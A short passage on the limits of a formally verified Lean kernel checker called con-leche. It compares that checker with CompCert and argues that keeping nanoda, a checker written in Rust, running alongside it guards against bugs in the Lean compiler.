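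The guarantee also has limits, as it did for the C compiler CompCert, in which Csmith found bugs only outside the proved parts. con-leche's guarantee depends on the Lean compiler being correct and on the proof stating the right property. A bug in that compiler would affect both con-leche and lean4lean, since both are written in Lean. It would not affect nanoda, which is written in Rust, and this is a reason to keep running nanoda as well.
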